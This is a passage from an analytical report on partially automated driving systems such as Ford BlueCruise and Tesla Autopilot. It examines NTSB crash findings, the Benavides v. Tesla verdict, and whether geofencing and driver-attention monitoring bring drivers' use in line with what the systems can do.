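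In Philadelphia, alcohol and speed could have caused a similar crash in an ordinary car. The driver had switched back to hands-free mode 86 seconds before impact, at 78 mph, after driving part of the way without it. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" mode, which suggests that she expected it to do much of the driving. But investigators could not determine how much experience she had with the car, so there is less basis for saying that many successful trips had made her complacent.

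### Ford's response

Ford pointed out in a statement that one of the two drivers was impaired by alcohol. It said it would take NTSB's recommendations "under serious consideration", Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026. The point about alcohol is fair, but it doesn't explain the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the driver was intoxicated and NTSB ruled out intoxication as a factor.

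NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said both crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA had three pending investigations into BlueCruise at the time.

### What could the drivers have known?

NHTSA suggests that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired Full Self-Driving, or that they were responsible for stepping in. Even a driver watching the road could miss the impairment. A driver can see fog, but not how much it has reduced the distance at which the software detects a car. Glare can be even more misleading, because a sun visor or sunglasses may help the driver but not the camera.

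Still, this is only a possibility, because NHTSA's notices and letter don't describe what any of the nine drivers said or where they were looking. Some may have been as distracted as the driver in San Antonio. The agency also hasn't said how long the hazards were visible, though it did for many of the Autopilot crashes. If fog hid a stopped car from the driver too, watching the road would not have been enough, and the driver would have needed to slow down before the car came into view.

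The Mach-E had the same weakness on every night drive at the speeds involved in the Ford crashes, but it mattered only when a car had stopped in the lane. The San Antonio driver had bought his Mach-E new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and NTSB considered him familiar with BlueCruise. If he had never come up behind a stationary car at high speed, he would have learned from all that driving that the system worked on freeways, as it nearly always did.

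He may not have known about the weakness either, because Ford left the 65 mph rule out of the manual. Lack of knowledge could therefore have contributed to both the Tesla and the Ford cases, but different information would have helped in each. An early alert could have made the Tesla drivers aware that the system's performance had just dropped. BlueCruise could not have usefully alerted the Philadelphia driver to the Hyundai, because its software registered an empty lane until the last half second.

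Knowing the rule might have made the San Antonio driver more careful about looking at the screen at 75 mph, but it probably would have had little effect on a driver who had been drinking.

Good calibration would also have required different things of the drivers. In fog or glare, a driver should rely on Full Self-Driving less than on the same road in clear weather, by slowing down or taking over. On Interstate 10, the driver followed Ford's rules when he switched BlueCruise on, and that choice may have been reasonable. His mistake was to stop watching the road, on a night when he had almost no traffic to look up for.

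## Does restricting where a system runs bring use into line with performance?

If software allows a system to run only where it performs well, drivers can stay within its limits without knowing them. Such restrictions can prevent use on unsuitable roads, but they have much less effect on how closely people supervise the system. Both BlueCruise crashes happened on roads that Ford had approved for hands-free driving.

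In the earlier example of a Volvo S90 driver, limiting the system to freeways would prevent all 44 miles of misuse on arterials. The driver would still leave the system off for 480 freeway miles where it would have worked, and would have no new reason to watch the road.

### What the software checks

A geofence compares the car's position with a map of approved roads. The map can show an intersection long before the car reaches it, but not snow that fell an hour ago. Other checks use what the car measures as it drives, such as lane markings, speed or whether a camera is blocked. A lane-marking check can detect that snow has covered the lines, but it can't distinguish a city street from a freeway when both are clearly marked.

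BlueCruise uses both kinds of check. NTSB lists the main differences between its two modes in the 2022 Mach-E:

| | Hands-on mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Type of road | No restriction | Blue Zones only |
| Signs of driver attention | Force on the steering wheel and direction of gaze | Direction of gaze |
| Highest cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |

Either mode starts only if lines are visible on both sides of the lane, the car is centered between them, and the driver is looking ahead and applying some force to the wheel. In hands-free mode the driver can then let go. Both modes also have limits on lane width and on how sharply the road may curve, so "no restriction" refers only to the class of road.

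When the car leaves the hands-free conditions, it can fall back to the hands-on mode. This happens automatically when a driver accelerates past 80 mph with hands off the wheel. Asking for more involvement at higher speed makes sense, but the hands-on mode has a much higher speed limit and gives its first alert only after detecting no force on the wheel for 15 seconds. A car at 80 mph covers a third of a mile in that time.

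A hands-on mode also does not guarantee that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. The NTSB cites a naturalistic study in which drivers using such systems got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

Nearly all of the conditions for using BlueCruise concern the lane or the driver. None tests whether the car could detect a stopped vehicle, and drivers can switch off automatic emergency braking and keep BlueCruise running. The conditions therefore match the limits of the car's steering fairly well, but they hardly match the limits of its braking.

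### The 2017 recommendations

In 2017, after the fatal crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit automation to the conditions they had designed it for, and asked NHTSA to verify that they did so. The NTSB cannot enforce either request.

Tesla, one of the six, did not respond to the report, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a later crash. NTSB eventually learned Tesla's position that the driver decides where a Level 2 system should operate. Tesla also contends that NHTSA rejected NTSB's recommendations, citing a June 2020 letter from the agency.

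The SAE standard supports Tesla's position, because it makes the driver responsible for deciding when to engage the system. But giving drivers that responsibility doesn't mean they decide well, and most drivers in the Dutch road test misjudged the city street.

### The Autopilot recall

On December 12, 2023, Tesla filed recall 23V838, which covered about 2 million cars. The company told NHTSA that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and promised a software update.

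According to the wording Teslarati quotes, the update included measures for drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or when approaching traffic controls. It could also suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility". It did not include a geofence, so drivers could still switch Autosteer on where the manual advised against it.

By the end of 2025, the update had reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024 the agency opened a recall query, RQ24009, to investigate whether the update worked. The query's scope includes whether Autopilot's controls are adequate to prevent use in environments for which Tesla did not design it.

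NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons for the query. Updated cars had been in 20 crashes of the kinds that led to the recall. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

In early tests with the camera covered, NHTSA found no difference between updated and older software in when the driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). A driver who covered the camera might therefore have avoided some of the stricter monitoring.

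The 20 crashes are weaker evidence. All fell into NHTSA's three main categories, and 14 were frontal crashes or cases where the driver had unintentionally switched off the steering. The other six were presumably on slippery roads, so some drivers apparently still used Autopilot outside Tesla's recommended conditions after the update. But NHTSA gave no mileage, so it is unclear from the count whether such use had become less common.

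NHTSA does not appear to have published any findings from its query. Whatever it concludes, making the restriction opt-in is a problem, because the drivers who most need it may be the least likely to turn it on.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The strongest legal test of Tesla's position so far came from a crash on a road that was not a controlled-access highway. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. He was on Card Sound Road, which has two undivided lanes, several curves and almost no lighting. Tesla's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

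McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

Tesla's restriction for roads like this one applied to speed. Away from highways and limited-access roads, the cruise control would not go above 45 mph. McGee overrode this limit by pressing the accelerator. Sixty-six seconds before the crash, the dashboard showed an alert that the cruise control would not brake. The override left the automated steering on, which made it easy to look away, but disabled the cruise control's braking, which might have slowed the car.

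McGee's beliefs about the car were also only partly right. He testified that he knew it would not stop for stop signs but thought it would stop for a parked car.

Suspending drivers from Autopilot limits who may use the system instead of where. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the suspensions in the later recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day.

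Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom ruled that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could activate it on roads it wasn't designed to handle (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025, the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The award against the company was $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

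Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Florida's attorney general has filed arguments there, according to Electrek, and they overlap with a failed state bill to limit carmakers' liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that backs Tesla, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed.

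The verdict doesn't establish that a car without a geofence is defective, because the jury might have reached the same result without the geofencing argument. The plaintiffs also alleged two other design defects, the lack of a camera to monitor the driver and the lack of automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, and argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

A geofence would probably have made this crash less likely, though it might not have prevented it. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee could still have pressed the accelerator with Autopilot unavailable, and other drivers run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But reaching for the floor at 62 mph is much harder for a driver who is also steering along a narrow road with drop-offs.

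### What NTSB recommends now

In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB credits Ford for using a geofence and a camera that monitors the driver, safeguards the board had urged other carmakers to adopt. It objects that the hands-on mode can run on most roads with suitable markings. The board now wants restrictions that depend on more than the type of road.

In letters following the report, NTSB (2026) asks the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that include maximum operating speeds based on what the whole system can do. It asks Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and to limit speeding in a way that accounts for traffic and road complexity.

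Speed limits are a sensible addition. With the reaction time and dry-road braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 145 m to stop from 80 mph and 258 m from 113 mph. NTSB reasonably calls the 113 mph limit "clearly excessive". That limit is well above the speeds that FMVSS 127 covers.

Both Fords crashed below the 80 mph limit on hands-free driving. Choosing a better limit is difficult, and NTSB doesn't propose one. A limit of 65 mph would keep the Mach-E below the speeds at which its cruise control doesn't respond to some stationary vehicles. But on the Texas interstate, where the posted limit is 70 mph, a car at 65 mph might be slower than the traffic around it, and many owners would presumably drive by hand. The car might also fail to recognize a stopped vehicle in the dark at 60 mph. A lower limit at night would match this weakness more closely than one that applied all day.

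Test results could provide a basis for such limits. Euro NCAP's current driver assistance protocol tests adaptive cruise control as the car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 81 mph. NTSB notes that none of IIHS, Consumer Reports and the US government's rating program evaluates adaptive cruise control.

NTSB also recommends that Level 2 cars record when the system was available and when it would not activate, which would help researchers more than drivers. Researchers could use these records to tell whether a driver chose to leave the system off or couldn't turn it on, which they can't determine from most studies of use. However, the board closed its 2017 request for mileage reports after judging NHTSA's response unacceptable, and it doesn't ask for mileage in any of its new recommendations to NHTSA.

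### Rules in Europe and China

The United States has no federal standard for where a Level 2 system may run. The closest equivalent abroad, UN Regulation 171, took effect in September 2024 and applies in Europe and other countries that have adopted it. It requires a carmaker to declare the boundaries within which its system is designed to assist, and the car must tell the driver when it detects that it has reached one. This is close to what the NTSB asked for in 2017, though the carmaker still chooses the boundaries.

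China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. The draft would require a system to recognize whether it is within its design conditions and not to activate outside them, though the final requirements may differ. This requirement is stricter than Tesla's approach in the United States, where the driver has to apply the condition stated in the manual.

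Both approaches depend on what the car can detect. A rule against running in fog has little effect if the software doesn't detect fog, and NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving for this defect.

Europe has also gone further on attention. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026. Euro NCAP, whose ratings are voluntary, sets stricter terms than Ford's system met in 2022:

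| | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Many short looks away | Not counted | Counted once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |

If the San Antonio driver had kept glancing as he did in his last 5 seconds, he would have reached Euro NCAP's 10-second total in about 11 seconds. Unlike a map of approved roads, a rule like this would address the behavior in that crash.

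### Would restriction change use or crashes?

A hard geofence is bound to change use, since the system can't run outside it. Its effect on crashes depends on what people do instead. If they drive the same miles by hand:

change in crashes = miles switched to manual driving × (manual crash rate − automated crash rate)

Restricting where a system runs prevents crashes only if driving with the system on the excluded roads is more dangerous than driving manually. The crash rate with the system on includes crashes caused by the driver's lapses as well as the system's failures.

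Nobody has published this comparison for Autopilot by type of road. For Full Self-Driving, Tesla's own figures suggest that restricting where the system runs could increase collisions. If the system accounted for the whole difference in collision rates in Tesla's 2025 data for arterials, removing it there would roughly triple major collisions on the affected miles. Some of the difference probably has other causes, but the figures are still a reason not to apply the same geofence to every system.

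Of the six NTSB-investigated Level 2 crashes discussed earlier, two happened on Florida roads with cross traffic. A geofence limiting automation to controlled-access highways would have kept it off in both. The geofence would have changed nothing in the other four, or in any of the sixteen emergency-scene crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot case. These crashes are not a representative sample, but they show that road type is only part of the problem.

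Drivers might also treat a geofence as a sign of where they can relax. In the IIHS survey, users of Super Cruise, which was geofenced, were more comfortable than Autopilot users letting the car drive unwatched on freeways, but less comfortable doing so on major roads with traffic lights. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the geofence may not explain this pattern.

Researchers could run a better test using GM's map of Super Cruise roads. Each time GM adds a road, they could compare the same owners' driving there before and after, ideally using similar roads not yet added as controls. They would need years of GM's mileage and crash data because serious crashes are rare.

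### The case against restriction

In its request to overturn the Benavides verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that a geofence would deprive drivers of a safety feature on every road outside it. It also said the plaintiffs had only speculated that geofencing would make driving safer overall. This is Tesla's best argument, but its success depends on the comparison of crash rates above, which Tesla is far better placed than anyone else to publish for Autopilot.

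A carmaker could also preserve much of the benefit by using a geofence to turn off only continuous steering. Emergency braking and collision warnings can stay on everywhere, because they don't encourage a driver to stop steering.

Tesla also argued that limiting use with a fixed map suits a system built around maps, whereas Autopilot follows lane markings with cameras and leaves the driver to judge weather and traffic. But a car can use a map to restrict where a system runs even if it doesn't steer by one. Tesla's software already limited cruise control to 45 mph on Card Sound Road because the road was not a highway, and it could have used the same information to keep Autosteer off.

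Tesla pointed out that only one of the more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, the Cadillac CT6, had a geofence. Tesla considered the CT6 a different kind of product because it was designed for hands-free driving. Cummings testified that other makers were already using geofences, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla's count may matter a great deal under Florida law, which judges a product by the state of the art when it was made, but it is much weaker evidence about safety, since most of the industry could have made the same mistake.

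The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that large verdicts could lead companies to leave out driver assistance altogether. A company might well be cautious about a new feature if a jury could later fault it for not adding more safeguards. Still, GM and Ford have kept selling geofenced systems and have expanded where they work, so people evidently buy systems that are restricted to certain locations.

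Maps can also be wrong. A new traffic light might not appear for months, or a good stretch of freeway might be missing. Even when the map is current, its road categories can be too coarse. Tesla's were in the Williston crash, where a "preferred" road had cross traffic. Combining the map with live checks would catch some of these errors. A mapping mistake is easier to correct than a driver's mistaken belief, because one update can reach every car.

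The most worrying objection is that a driver who sees Ford's hands-free light come on could reasonably conclude that Ford has checked the road and found it safe. But Ford has mainly checked the road's access, mapping, lane width and curves, and the light comes on at night as well as during the day.

Better monitoring is one answer, but the NTSB also wants systems designed to keep drivers involved. It cites research on cars that let the driver share the steering. These cars hold the lane less precisely, and drivers notice this and stay more engaged. The approach requires hands on the wheel, so it would mean giving up the hands-free driving that many buyers of BlueCruise and Super Cruise are paying for.
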